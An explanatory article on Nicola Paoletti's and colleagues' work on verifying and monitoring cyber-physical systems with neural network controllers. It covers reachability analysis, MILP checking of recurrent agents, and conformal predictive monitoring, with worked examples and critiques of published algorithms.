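# Nicola Paoletti on verifying closed-loop systems with neural network controllers

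## Why checking the network is not enough to check the system

Nicola Paoletti is a computer scientist who works on safety guarantees for physical systems controlled by software, especially neural networks. He is a Senior Lecturer at King's College London and deputy head of its Software Systems group, according to the college's staff page *Nicola Paoletti*. He previously held posts at Oxford, Stony Brook and Royal Holloway, and much of his earlier work dealt with medical devices such as pacemakers and insulin pumps. On his own web page, *Nicola Paoletti*, he describes his aim as combining formal analysis (mathematical proof about a system's behaviour) with learning from data. The resulting guarantees should account for the uncertainty of learned components and their brittleness (their tendency to fail after small changes in the input). A £300,000 grant, announced in King's College London's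 *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025), extends this work to language models.

### Plant, controller and closed loop

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers monitor and control. One example is an automatic insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. In *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (2017), Paoletti, Liu and colleagues designed the control software for such a pump and tested it on simulated patients.

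The plant is the physical process being controlled, here the patient's body, which the study models with differential equations in 14 variables. The controller, or policy, is the rule that turns observations of the plant into actions. A sensor gives a glucose reading about every five minutes, and the controller sets the rate of insulin. The controller in the 2017 design solves an optimisation problem at each step, but in Paoletti's later work a neural network usually replaces this optimisation. Each dose changes the state of the body, which affects the next reading and therefore the next dose. The controller and plant together form a closed loop. An open-loop analysis examines the controller alone, on inputs the analyst has fixed in advance.

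A run is the sequence of states that the closed loop passes through. One controller can produce many runs because the starting state and the meals vary. The reachable set at a given time contains every state that the closed loop can be in at that time. If the reachable sets contain no unsafe state up to some time limit, then every run is safe up to that limit. Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so verification tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set and perhaps some states that can never occur. If the over-approximations contain no unsafe state, the system is safe up to the time limit, but finding an unsafe state in one doesn't prove that the system is unsafe, because that state may never occur.

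Requirements about whole runs are usually written in temporal logic, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes. Its basic form adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". An extension called signal temporal logic (STL) adds numerical thresholds and time windows. For the pump, one requirement might be that glucose always stays between 3.9 and 11.1 mmol/L, the range that Paoletti and Liu's study treats as normal. Another might be that glucose above 11.1 always returns below that level within three hours. STL also assigns each run a satisfaction margin, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. For "glucose is always at least 3.9", the margin is the lowest glucose value in the run minus 3.9, so a run that dips to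 3.5 has a margin of −0.4.

### One output and a whole run

Much of the research on verifying neural networks concerns single outputs. The verifier tries to prove that the output stays the same, or within a permitted range, for all inputs within a small distance of a given input. The proof does not involve time. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, point out that requirements on a network are usually conditions on its outputs, while requirements on a closed loop are usually conditions on the states of the plant. The plant's response to the network's outputs connects the two kinds of requirement.

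An invented example illustrates how much depends on that response. Let the plant have a single state variable x, which changes at each step according to

x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t),

where u is the controller's action, and let "safe" mean |x| ≤ 1. Without control, any deviation from zero grows by half at every step. The intended control law is u = −0.6x, which turns the factor 1.5 into 0.9, so that deviations shrink. Suppose that engineers train a network to imitate this law, and that a verifier proves its output to be within 0.2 of −0.6x for every safe state. The network has passed its check.

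In the closed loop the state now follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + e(t), where e(t) is the network's error and lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The worst case is an error that always pushes in the same direction, as it would if the network computed −0.6x + 0.2. Starting from x = 0, the state after t steps is then

x(t) = 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(t−1)) = 2 × (1 − 0.9^t).

It reaches 0.937 at step 6 and 1.043 at step 7, which is outside the safe range, although no single output was off by more than the permitted 0.2. Another network that meets the same tolerance, such as one that computes exactly −0.6x, might keep the system safe forever, so checking the network does not show whether the system is safe.

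With a tolerance of 0.09, the worst case approaches 0.9 but never exceeds it. In general, a tolerance of ε allows the state to approach 10ε, so the largest acceptable tolerance for this plant and this law is 0.1. That limit depends on the plant. If the plant multiplied deviations by 1.1 instead of 1.5, the same law would give a factor of 0.5, and the network with tolerance 0.2 would never take the state beyond 0.4. If the plant multiplied them by 1.6, the factor would be 1, the errors would accumulate without shrinking, and no tolerance above zero would be acceptable for a run of unlimited length.

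### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, provides a similar example with real networks. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no action. In an early prototype, 45 small neural networks replaced a very large lookup table, and these networks became a popular benchmark for verification tools. A typical benchmark property is that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, object that satisfying such properties "does not prove the system is safe", because safety also depends on how the aircraft responds and on what the networks command later.

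They therefore analysed the closed loop, generously assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every command, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from the states that count as a near mid-air collision, with less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation, and computed backwards to see whether any run could lead there from outside the system's operating range of 60,760 feet. They rounded the networks' inputs to make the search finite. The search usually found an unsafe run in less than a minute, and the near-collisions still happened when they ran the original networks from the same starting states without rounding.

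In one of these runs, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into that path. Random testing rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters and found an average of about 17 unsafe runs per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their vertical separation changed during the encounter.

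For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved that the version of the system with rounded inputs avoids every near-collision, at least at the one-second intervals they checked. At 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision with the original networks. Their analysis assumed perfect sensors and intruders that don't turn. The near-collision is stronger evidence against the system because it happened even under these ideal conditions, but the safety proof is weaker evidence for it because real sensors are noisy and real intruders turn.

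Tran and Xiang consider it unclear when a system with learned components can be verified by checking each component separately and combining the results into a guarantee for the whole.

### Further difficulties of the loop

The invented plant has one variable, its controller observes that variable exactly, and its equation is correct. Most real systems are less convenient.

Errors accumulate in the verifier's calculations as well as in the plant. Some early methods computed a box around all possible outputs of the network and passed it to a separate tool that analysed the plant. Manganaris and colleagues report that approximation errors often compounded rapidly when tools combined the two analyses directly. The invented example with tolerance 0.09 suggests why. If x lies between −r and r, a box records the range of the network's outputs but not that positive states go with negative outputs.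 The tool must therefore allow for a next state as large as 1.5r + 0.6r + 0.09. Its bound grows from 0.09 to 0.279, 0.676 and 1.509, so the proof fails at step 4 even though the system never exceeds 0.9.

A second problem is that the controller can observe the patient's state only partially. An insulin pump's glucose sensor gives noisy readings from the fluid between the cells, where glucose levels lag behind those in the blood, so the controller works from an estimate. In simulations by Paoletti and colleagues, the patient's glucose was in the normal range more than 94% of the time when the estimator reconstructed the unknown meals along with the state. It was in range only about 44% of the time with a standard extended Kalman filter, which used the expected meal instead of the actual one. Analyzing the dosing rule alone would not have revealed this difference.

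Some controllers use memory to deal with partial observation. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) covers systems in which an action can depend on every observation so far, so the verifier has to track the network's internal state as well as the plant's.

Feedback can also cause failures that fixed test data do not reveal well. Some pacemakers adjust their pacing rate to the patient's activity, which they estimate partly from the QT interval, a part of the heart's electrical signal that shortens during exertion. A faster heartbeat also shortens the interval, so the device can respond to its own pacing as if it were exercise and speed up further. Paoletti, Patanè and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Closed-loop quantitative verification of rate-adaptive pacemakers*, connected the pacemaker to a heart model that generates the sensor signals as the simulation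 runs. This setup reproduced these runaway episodes more accurately than an earlier one that used prerecorded signals.

Finally, a proof applies to the model of the plant, and the real plant may differ. If the factor in the invented example were really 1.55 instead of 1.5, the tolerance of 0.09 would no longer be enough, and the state could leave the safe range at step 16. The methods that compute reachable sets step by step need highly accurate models, and Manganaris and colleagues note that most demonstrations so far involve small simulated systems. In the insulin study, the controller predicts glucose with the same equations that simulate the patient. Glucose stayed in the normal range more than 97% of the time even when meals came an hour later than the controller expected, but this is little evidence of how the controller would handle a patient whose body works differently from the model.

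### Three ways to describe an uncertain environment

Verification also requires a description of whatever the controller cannot determine, such as the patient's next meal. An analyst might assume only that breakfast contains 40 to 60 grams of carbohydrate and is eaten between 6 and 10 in the morning, or might also assume that all amounts and times in those ranges are equally likely. The analyst could instead start from a record of the patient's past breakfasts.

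The first description gives a set of possibilities without probabilities, and computer scientists call such an environment non-deterministic. Hosseini and colleagues use this form, with a set of possible next states for each state and action. It permits a guarantee that covers every run the model allows, however unlikely. The guarantee is cautious because a very unusual sequence of meals counts as much as an ordinary day. It also does not hold if breakfast contains 70 grams, which the model does not allow.

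If the environment is stochastic with a known probability distribution, it is possible to bound the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state. Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues (2017) did this for insulin control with random meals in *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. Their controllers follow a classical formula with three adjustable constants, and the method searches for the constants that make an unsafe state least likely. It can compute an interval that provably contains this probability, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A variant based on sampling needs less computation and gives an interval that contains the probability with a chosen level of confidence. Both depend on the assumed distribution being correct.

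When the distribution is unknown, a model or predictor learned from data can give a statistical guarantee, which holds with a chosen probability as long as new cases come from the same source as the data. The data can be used to learn the plant's behaviour or to calibrate a predictor. Conformal prediction uses calibration to turn a predictor's output into a set that contains the truth with a chosen probability. In the insulin study, Paoletti and colleagues used data to learn sets of plausible meals. They grouped 8,611 participants in a US health survey by eating pattern and built the sets for one group with two error levels, both 20%. The first is the chance that the sample was misleading and the guarantee fails. Otherwise, a constraint that the controller satisfies for every meal in the set holds for an actual meal with a probability of at least 80%. The theorem behind this guarantee covers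 only constraints that are concave in the uncertain quantities, and nonlinear glucose dynamics do not always produce such constraints. It also assumes that the recorded meals are independent draws from the same distribution as future meals, and a patient who starts working night shifts would break that assumption.

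## Checking every possible run of the closed loop

To check whether any run violates a requirement in a non-deterministic environment, Hosseini and colleagues express the problem as linear constraints for a solver. Their 2025 method covers several controllers, called agents, acting at once. Each agent can have memory, and requirements can have no time limit. They note that earlier methods for closed loops had at least two of four restrictions: a single agent, no memory, no uncertainty in the environment, or a fixed time limit.

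### Agents with memory

At step t the environment is in a state x(t), a list of numbers. Agent i receives an observation o_i(t), which depends on x(t) but may leave parts of it out. The agent combines the observation with its hidden state h_i(t), the numbers that serve as its memory, to produce an action and an updated memory:

(a_i(t), h_i(t+1)) = r_i(o_i(t), h_i(t)).

The environment can then move to any state in the set τ(x(t), a_1(t), …, a_s(t)), where s is the number of agents. In the experiments, the function r_i is a recurrent neural network, which feeds some of its values back in at the next step. Two runs can pass through the same physical state with different memories and then continue differently. The requirements, however, concern only x. They combine linear inequalities of the form c·x ≤ d using the operators of temporal logic.

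The method assumes that a finite number of linear inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", describe the environment, the observations, the networks and the starting states. Networks built from ReLU units fit this description exactly. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network computes one linear function in each of many regions of its input space. If the environment's equations contain sines or products of variables, the analyst has to approximate them with linear pieces.

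Under this assumption, requirements with a time limit are decidable, meaning an algorithm can always reach the correct answer. The number of variables describing the state at step t grows only in proportion to t, so the question remains finite. Requirements without a time limit are undecidable in general, because even small piecewise-linear systems can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. A method for unlimited time must therefore sometimes return "unknown" or fail to finish.

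### Bounds that grow too fast

The algorithm in the paper that needs the least computation is bound propagation through time. It starts with a lower and an upper bound for every variable, uses them to compute bounds for the next step, and repeats this until it reaches the step of interest. At each step, the bounds form a box that over-approximates the reachable set.

A small recurrent network in the paper shows the cost of this simplification. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ can take any values between 0 and 1 at each step, and it computes

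y₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂),

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

z(t) = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z(t−1)), with z(0) = 0.

The output z must be at most 2. Taken separately, y₁ lies between 0 and 1, and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ appears able to reach 1. The upper bound on z is therefore 1 at step 1, 2 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. The algorithm proves that z meets this requirement at step 2 and returns "unknown" at step 3.

In fact z is always 0, because y₁ − y₂ is never positive. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, y₂ equals x₁ + x₂. If x₂ is at least x₁, then y₁ − y₂ is −2x₁, and otherwise it is −x₁ − x₂. The box does not capture this because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, although y₁ can only be 1 when y₂ is also 1.

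A more refined form of bound propagation uses linear functions of the inputs as bounds instead of numbers. For a ReLU unit whose input v lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the upper bound u(v − ℓ)/(u − ℓ) on the output. In the example, this gives y₁ ≤ 0.5(x₂ − x₁ + 1), so y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5. The bound on z now grows by 0.5 per step instead of 1. This proves the requirement at steps 3 and 4, but at step 5 the bound is 2.5 and the proof fails.

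The final comparison with the requirement also needs care. To show that c·x ≤ d throughout a box, the verifier has to compare d with the maximum of c·x over the whole box. For a box with lower bounds ℓ_i and upper bounds u_i, this maximum is

Σ_i max(c_i ℓ_i, c_i u_i).

A linear expression is largest at the corner of the box that takes the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. As printed, the algorithm checks only the corner with all the lower bounds and the corner with all the upper bounds, so it can miss a violation when the coefficients have mixed signs. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both range from 0 to 1, the requirement x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5 holds at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but fails at (1, 0).

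### The exact method

When the bounds are inconclusive, Hosseini and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear function under linear constraints while some variables may take only whole-number values. Each ReLU unit gets a variable δ that is 1 if the unit passes its input on and 0 if it outputs zero. If the input v lies between L < 0 and U > 0, the usual encoding of the output y is

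y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ Uδ, y ≤ v − L(1 − δ).

These constraints force y = v when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. The algorithm writes such constraints for the step of interest, then for the step before it, and so on back to the starting states. The solver then searches for the largest value of c·x that any run can produce. Because the constraints describe the reachable set exactly, the requirement holds if and only if this value is at most d. For the small network, the largest possible z(3) is 0, so the requirement holds.

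An exact check takes a lot of computation because every δ can double the number of cases. The small network has three ReLU units, so three steps involve nine δ variables and up to 512 combinations. Adaptive splitting uses the quickly computed bounds to remove some of these variables in advance. Here the bounds show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the second unit always passes its input on and needs no δ. That leaves six variables and at most 64 combinations.

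The paper's two predecessors handled memory less efficiently. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019), Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues converted the recurrent network into an equivalent one without memory, whose size grows rapidly with the number of steps. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2023), Hosseini and Lomuscio encoded the recurrence directly as a MILP problem. The 2025 method adds the bounds, adaptive splitting, and support for multiple agents and a wider range of requirements.

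### Requirements without a time limit

Checking a finite number of steps is sometimes enough to settle a requirement about unlimited time. If every run reaches a target within k steps, then "eventually reach the target" is true. Different runs may reach it at different steps, so the solver must search for a run that misses the target at every step up to k. A single violation within k steps refutes "always stay safe". But finite unrolling can't prove that a system always stays safe, or that some run never reaches its target.

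To prove that the system is always safe, the method looks for an invariant, a set of states that contains all the starting states and that no run can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system never becomes unsafe. In the invented plant from the previous section, the next state is 0.9x plus the network's error. If that error is at most 0.09, the interval from −0.9 to 0.9 is an invariant because it maps into itself (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.9).

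Finding an invariant automatically is harder than checking one. One search in the paper starts from the initial states and adds newly reachable states until a step adds nothing new. In the invented plant, a search from x = 0 never reaches that point, because the reachable interval keeps growing towards ±0.9. Another search starts from all possible states and computes where they can be after each step. If the model limits x to between −2 and 2, and the network's tolerance holds in that whole range, the interval shrinks until it fits inside the safe range after 23 steps. The system is then safe forever, provided the actual runs are also safe during those first steps. The paper's algorithm runs both searches and stops at a chosen depth. Its printed loop begins checking at step 1, so the starting states need a separate check.

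To refute the claim that a system eventually reaches its target, the method searches for a run that returns to an earlier state, memory included, without having reached the target. The environment can make the same choices again, so this run can repeat the cycle forever. Some runs miss their target without repeating a state. For example, a value that halves at each step never reaches zero and never repeats, so the search result is "unknown".

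The paper defines such a cycle correctly, but its Algorithm 3 performs a weaker test, even in the conference proceedings version. For each step, the algorithm computes the set of states that runs can occupy without having reached the target, and it reports a failure if the sets for two different steps overlap. An overlap doesn't prove that a cycle exists, because one run may visit the shared state at the earlier step and a different run at the later one.

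Suppose that x starts at 0 or 1 and increases by 1 at each step, and that the target is x ≥ 5. The possible states are {0, 1} at the start and {1, 2} one step later. Both sets contain 1, so the printed algorithm reports that the system can miss its target, yet every run reaches 5 within five steps. A correct test would require x(t) = x(t′) and h(t) = h(t′) for two different steps of the same run. These equations have no solution in the example, and they are easy to add because the MILP problem already has variables for every step.

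### Results on four simulated tasks

Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on three tasks from Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated control problems, and one from PettingZoo, a similar collection of problems with several agents. They trained the recurrent networks by reinforcement learning and allowed 10,000 seconds per query on a 16-core workstation.

In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The cart had to stay within one unit of the centre forever, and the pole's angle had to stay below a limit of 4.5, 6, 9 or 18 degrees. The invariant search proved all four versions for a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, taking 5 to 12 seconds each. For a network with a single layer of 16 units, it refuted all four in less than 3 seconds each. For a single layer of 32 units, it proved the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on the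 6-degree and 18-degree limits, even though both follow from the 4.5-degree proof. The printed formula limits the angle in only one direction, although the text describes a pole that stays balanced.

The Pendulum task used "eventually" requirements, which the agent met by swinging a pendulum to within a given distance of upright. Bound propagation alone settled none of the 12 queries, and the searches went up to 20 steps deep. Queries took 32 to 183 seconds with a single layer of 10 units and 2,156 to 6,903 seconds with a single layer of 20. With two layers of 10 units, one query took 8,626 seconds and the other three ran out of time. The paper concludes that the 10-unit network performed worst. This conclusion is reliable only if the code looks for cycles in single runs, as the paper's definition requires, and not for overlapping sets, as in the printed algorithm.

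Lunar Lander provides the comparison with earlier methods. The agent, with two recurrent layers of 32 units, steers a landing craft in unpredictable wind. The requirement was that the craft's tilt be below a limit after exactly t steps. These are the run times in seconds for a limit of 9 degrees:

| Step | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
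| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 437.1 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 7,972.0 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 8 | timeout | 393.9 | 287.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 2,241.2 | 553.3 |

The paper describes the improvement over the 2023 method as around an order of magnitude at larger time steps, but in its own figures the new method was between 1.3 and 4 times as fast from step 4 onwards, across the three tilt limits. The gains were much larger at the first steps, where bound propagation alone was enough. The new method was about 50 times as fast as the 2019 method at step 4 and at least 150 times as fast at step 5.

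In the PettingZoo task, two or four agents try to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Each agent had two recurrent layers of 8 units. The requirements applied only to the first agent and had time limits of up to nine steps. Run times grew almost exponentially with the limit. The paper reports that the formula for reaching a landmark and staying there held, but the formula for repeatedly reaching a landmark failed. This is impossible because an agent that stays at a landmark also keeps reaching it, so the paper probably swaps the two formulas.

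### How far exhaustive checking reaches

These experiments used small networks and short horizons. Ten steps cover a small fraction of a landing, and the exact method's run time roughly doubled between steps 8 and 10. A controller that acts more often also needs more steps to cover the same period. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, report that existing methods can guarantee safety only in a smaller region when the control frequency rises, even though more frequent control usually works better.

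Approximating the plant adds another difference between the verified model and the system. All of the Gymnasium tasks involve trigonometric functions, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with linear pieces. They note that such approximations can be arbitrarily precise, but they state no error bound for these tasks. A proof applies to the original equations only if the model's set of possible next states is large enough to include the approximation error. In the invented plant, the total error per step must not exceed 0.1, so a network error of 0.09 leaves 0.01 for the approximation. Including the error also makes refutations inconclusive, as with any over-approximation. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues treat the controller the same way, replacing the network with linear pieces and adding enough uncertainty to each piece to cover the difference.

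The agents in these experiments also observe very little, from two numbers in Cart Pole to 16 in the four-agent task. A camera image contains far more, and there is no established mathematical description of all the images a camera might record. In the taxiing aircraft that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues study, a second neural network replaces the camera and generates an 8-by-16-pixel image from the aircraft's position and heading, so the proof covers only the images this network can generate. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid modelling images by assuming a limit on the error in the estimated state. Their method finds the starting states from which the worst possible sequence of errors leads to a failure, and it can use the plant's non-linear equations directly. The guarantee depends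 on the assumed limit, and a limit wide enough to be credible may make the analysis too cautious to prove much.

Other recent tools accept over-approximation to handle larger plants. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, combine linear bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the plant, each with an interval that contains the error. In a test with six linked quadrotors and 72 state variables, they computed reachable sets for 100 steps in about 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor. The position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated samples. But on longer runs of a single quadrotor, the continuous-time sets became much looser, and some became infinite. Li and colleagues' verifier divides the input box into smaller boxes when its bounds are inconclusive, and can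 process tens of thousands of them at once. They consider MILP methods hard to scale, partly because these methods make little use of parallel hardware.

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools of this kind on shared problems, and *ARCH25* (2025) lists five tools and 12 benchmarks for neural network control systems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a verifier on nine of the 2025 problems, including a cruise controller with five layers of 20 ReLU units. It replaces the plants' differential equations with fixed time steps, so its proofs apply to the stepwise model. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) describes its typical controllers as feedforward networks, which have no memory. Some general tools do support memory, including NNV, which can analyse both recurrent networks and neural network control systems, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition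 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Hosseini and colleagues' method is still unusual in combining memory, several agents and requirements over unlimited time, but it handles much smaller plants than the fastest reachability tools can.

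## Predicting violations from data, with a stated error rate

Exact reachability is usually too slow to run while the plant is operating. Hosseini and colleagues' ten-step check of Lunar Lander, for example, took far longer than a landing craft can go without a new command. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) describe an alternative, predictive monitoring, in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*. Engineers run the slow analysis in advance on many sampled states and train a neural network to reproduce the results. During operation, the network predicts from the current state whether a violation is coming. This takes a millisecond or less, but the network is sometimes wrong, so the method also has to bound the error rate.

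### Learning which states lead to danger

In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018), Phan, Paoletti and colleagues call a state positive if the system can reach an unsafe state from it within a fixed time. They sampled states, labelled each one with a reachability checker (or with a simulator if only one run can start from each state), and trained a classifier on the labelled states. When positive states are rare, random sampling finds too few of them, so they also simulated the system backwards from unsafe states to collect more.

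They tested the method on six simulated systems with 2 to 29 variables, including a cruise controller, a quadcopter and a helicopter. The best classifier for each system labeled between 99.25% and 99.98% of the test states correctly, and each prediction took about a millisecond. The two hardest systems needed a million training states. For a car powertrain, accuracy rose from 96.68% with 20,000 training states to 99.25% with a million.

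The best classifiers missed a violation in at most 0.33% of the test states. That figure is a share of all test states, including the safe ones. If only 1% of the states were dangerous, a rate of 0.33% would mean the classifier missed a third of them.

To reduce the misses, Phan and colleagues used a search algorithm to look for dangerous states that the classifier labelled safe, added them to the training data, and repeated the process. For three systems, the search found no more misses after five to ten rounds, and false alarms rose slightly. For the powertrain, 150 rounds reduced the miss rate only from 0.33% to 0.15%. Phan and colleagues prove that the process eventually removes all misses with high probability, but the proof assumes that the search finds a missed state whenever one exists.

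### Rejecting doubtful predictions

In 2019 Paoletti and co-authors added a second classifier that decides whether to trust the first, and called the combination neural predictive monitoring. The second classifier bases its decision on a comparison with calibration states, which are labelled states held out of the training data.

Suppose the network gives the current state a likelihood of 0.97 for "safe" and 0.03 for "dangerous". Each label's score is one minus its likelihood, so the scores are 0.03 and 0.97. For each label, the monitor then computes the share of calibration states whose correct label scored at least as high. Suppose these shares are 0.60 for "safe" and 0.01 for "dangerous". The prediction's credibility is 0.60, the share for the predicted label, and its confidence is 0.99, one minus the share for the other label. Low confidence means that the other label is plausible too,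 while low credibility means that even the predicted label fits badly, perhaps because the state is unlike the training data. The second classifier learns which combinations of credibility and confidence tend to accompany errors, and it rejects predictions with those combinations.

Rejections also show where more training data would help. The engineers draw a large pool of new states, label some of those the monitor rejects, and retrain the monitor with them.

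Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, extended the method to systems whose sensors give noisy readings of only part of the state. The monitor receives a short sequence of recent readings. In one version, a single network maps the readings directly to a label. In the other, a first network estimates the states behind the readings and a second network classifies them. A final round of training adjusts both networks together, so that the classifier adapts to the estimator's errors. The two-step version performed slightly better overall. These are its results on five of the six simulated systems, with 50,000 training sequences and 10,000 test sequences for each:

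| System | Accuracy | Missed violations that the rejection rule caught | Predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 98.42% | 81 of 91 | 10.01% |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.68% | 17 of 17 | 3.51% |
| Three water tanks | 98.93% | 52 of 56 | 10.46% |
| Enzyme reactions | 99.24% | 52 of 52 | 6.11% |
| Helicopter | 99.84% | 8 of 8 | 4.03% |

The helicopter model has 28 variables, and the monitor received only a noisy altitude reading. It made 16 errors, eight missed violations and eight false alarms. The rejection rule rejected all 16, but it rejected about 400 predictions in total, or 25 for each error. For the pendulum, the rule failed to reject ten missed violations. One round of retraining reduced the average rejection rate from 9% to 6%, but the rule still failed to reject six missed violations for the pendulum.

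### Conformal prediction, step by step

A yes-or-no label is too coarse for a stochastic system, because some runs from a state may be safe while others are not. Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022), in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, therefore predict an interval for the satisfaction margin. For an error rate of 10%, the method works as follows:

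1. Sample states, simulate 50 runs from each, and compute the margin of every run. Set some of the states aside for calibration.
2. Use the other states to train a network that predicts two values for any state: a lower value that 5% of the margins should fall below, and an upper value that 5% should exceed.
3. Give each calibration run with margin m the score max(lower − m, m − upper). The score is positive if m lies outside the predicted interval and negative if it lies inside.
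4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it τ.
5. During operation, predict the lower and upper values for the current state, then subtract τ from the lower value and add it to the upper one.

The training in step 2 penalizes errors asymmetrically. For the lower value, it penalizes a prediction that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the average penalty is smallest when 5% of the margins lie below the prediction.

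With 99 calibration runs, step 4 selects the 90th smallest score. Suppose this score is 0.12 and the network predicts a lower margin of 0.30 for the current state. The corrected lower bound is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, which is above zero, so the monitor predicts safety. If the network had predicted 0.10, the corrected lower bound would be −0.02, and the monitor would label the state risky if the upper bound were above zero.

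The 90th score is the right one because, if the new run comes from the same source as the 99 calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all 100 scores. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, so the run's margin lies inside the corrected interval. This holds however inaccurate the network is, although a poor network produces high scores and therefore wide intervals. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration runs and the new run would not change their joint distribution.

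The 2022 study tested the method on simulated anaesthesia delivery, a heated tank, heating in several rooms, and a network of genes. The method's intervals were on average 34% wider than the range that contained 90% of the simulated margins. Anaesthesia was the hardest case, with intervals 2.7 times as wide as that range. The monitor classified 83% of the anaesthesia states correctly, gave an unnecessarily uncertain result for 14.5%, and labelled the remaining 2.5% safe although they were risky or unsafe.

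The paper concludes that the method always met its guarantees, but in the anaesthesia test the intervals covered only 87.98% of the margins. Chance could explain this gap. The theorem also does not fit the design exactly, because runs from the same state resemble each other and the ranking argument strictly needs one calibration run per state.

Cairoli and colleagues also combine monitors for two requirements that must both hold. The margin for "A and B" is the smaller of the two separate margins. One option is to take the smaller of the two lower values and the smaller of the two upper values, then calibrate the result again. The other is to use the union of the two calibrated intervals. In general the union guarantees only 80% coverage, not the 90% they claim, although it covered more than 90% in their experiments. For example, suppose both intervals run from 0 to 1. In 10% of runs the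 margin for A is −1 and the margin for B is 0.5, in another 10% the values are swapped, and in the rest both are 0.5. Each interval covers its own margin 90% of the time, but the smaller margin lies outside the union in 20% of runs.

### An average over states and calibration samples

The goal in the 2022 paper is an interval that is right with 90% probability for each state. Conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average over states and calibration samples. A monitor can reach that average by covering every run from the easiest 80% of states and only half of the runs from the rest, so the interval for the current state may be less than 90% reliable.

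It also does not limit the error rate to 10% among the states that the monitor labels safe. If the monitor predicts safety for only a fifth of all states, all its errors could fall in that fifth, and half of the runs from those states could end in a violation.

Coverage also depends on which calibration runs the engineers drew. Across different sets of 99 runs, and assuming no tied scores, the true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 101), or about 0.03, so a particular monitor might well cover 87% or 93% of new runs. With 999 calibration runs, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01.

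The error rate applies to one prediction, and a monitor makes many during a run. If each prediction has at most a 10% chance of error, the summed bound reaches 100% after ten predictions, and the guarantee no longer limits the chance that at least one was wrong. Successive states in a run also depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable with independently sampled calibration states. When Cairoli and colleagues applied the monitor along simulated runs, its intervals were sometimes slightly too narrow and sometimes slightly too wide.

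### When the controller changes

The main objection to these guarantees is that they don't carry over to a controller that has not yet run, which is often the one engineers want to assess. A new controller takes the plant to different states, and the same state can lead to different margins, so the calibration runs no longer represent the new runs. If 25% of the runs under the new controller scored above 0.12, the interval in the worked example would cover 75% of them instead of 90%. Switching to a backup after an alarm has a similar effect, because it changes which states follow. Retraining on rejected states also breaks exchangeability, although it increased the measured coverage in the 2021 experiments.

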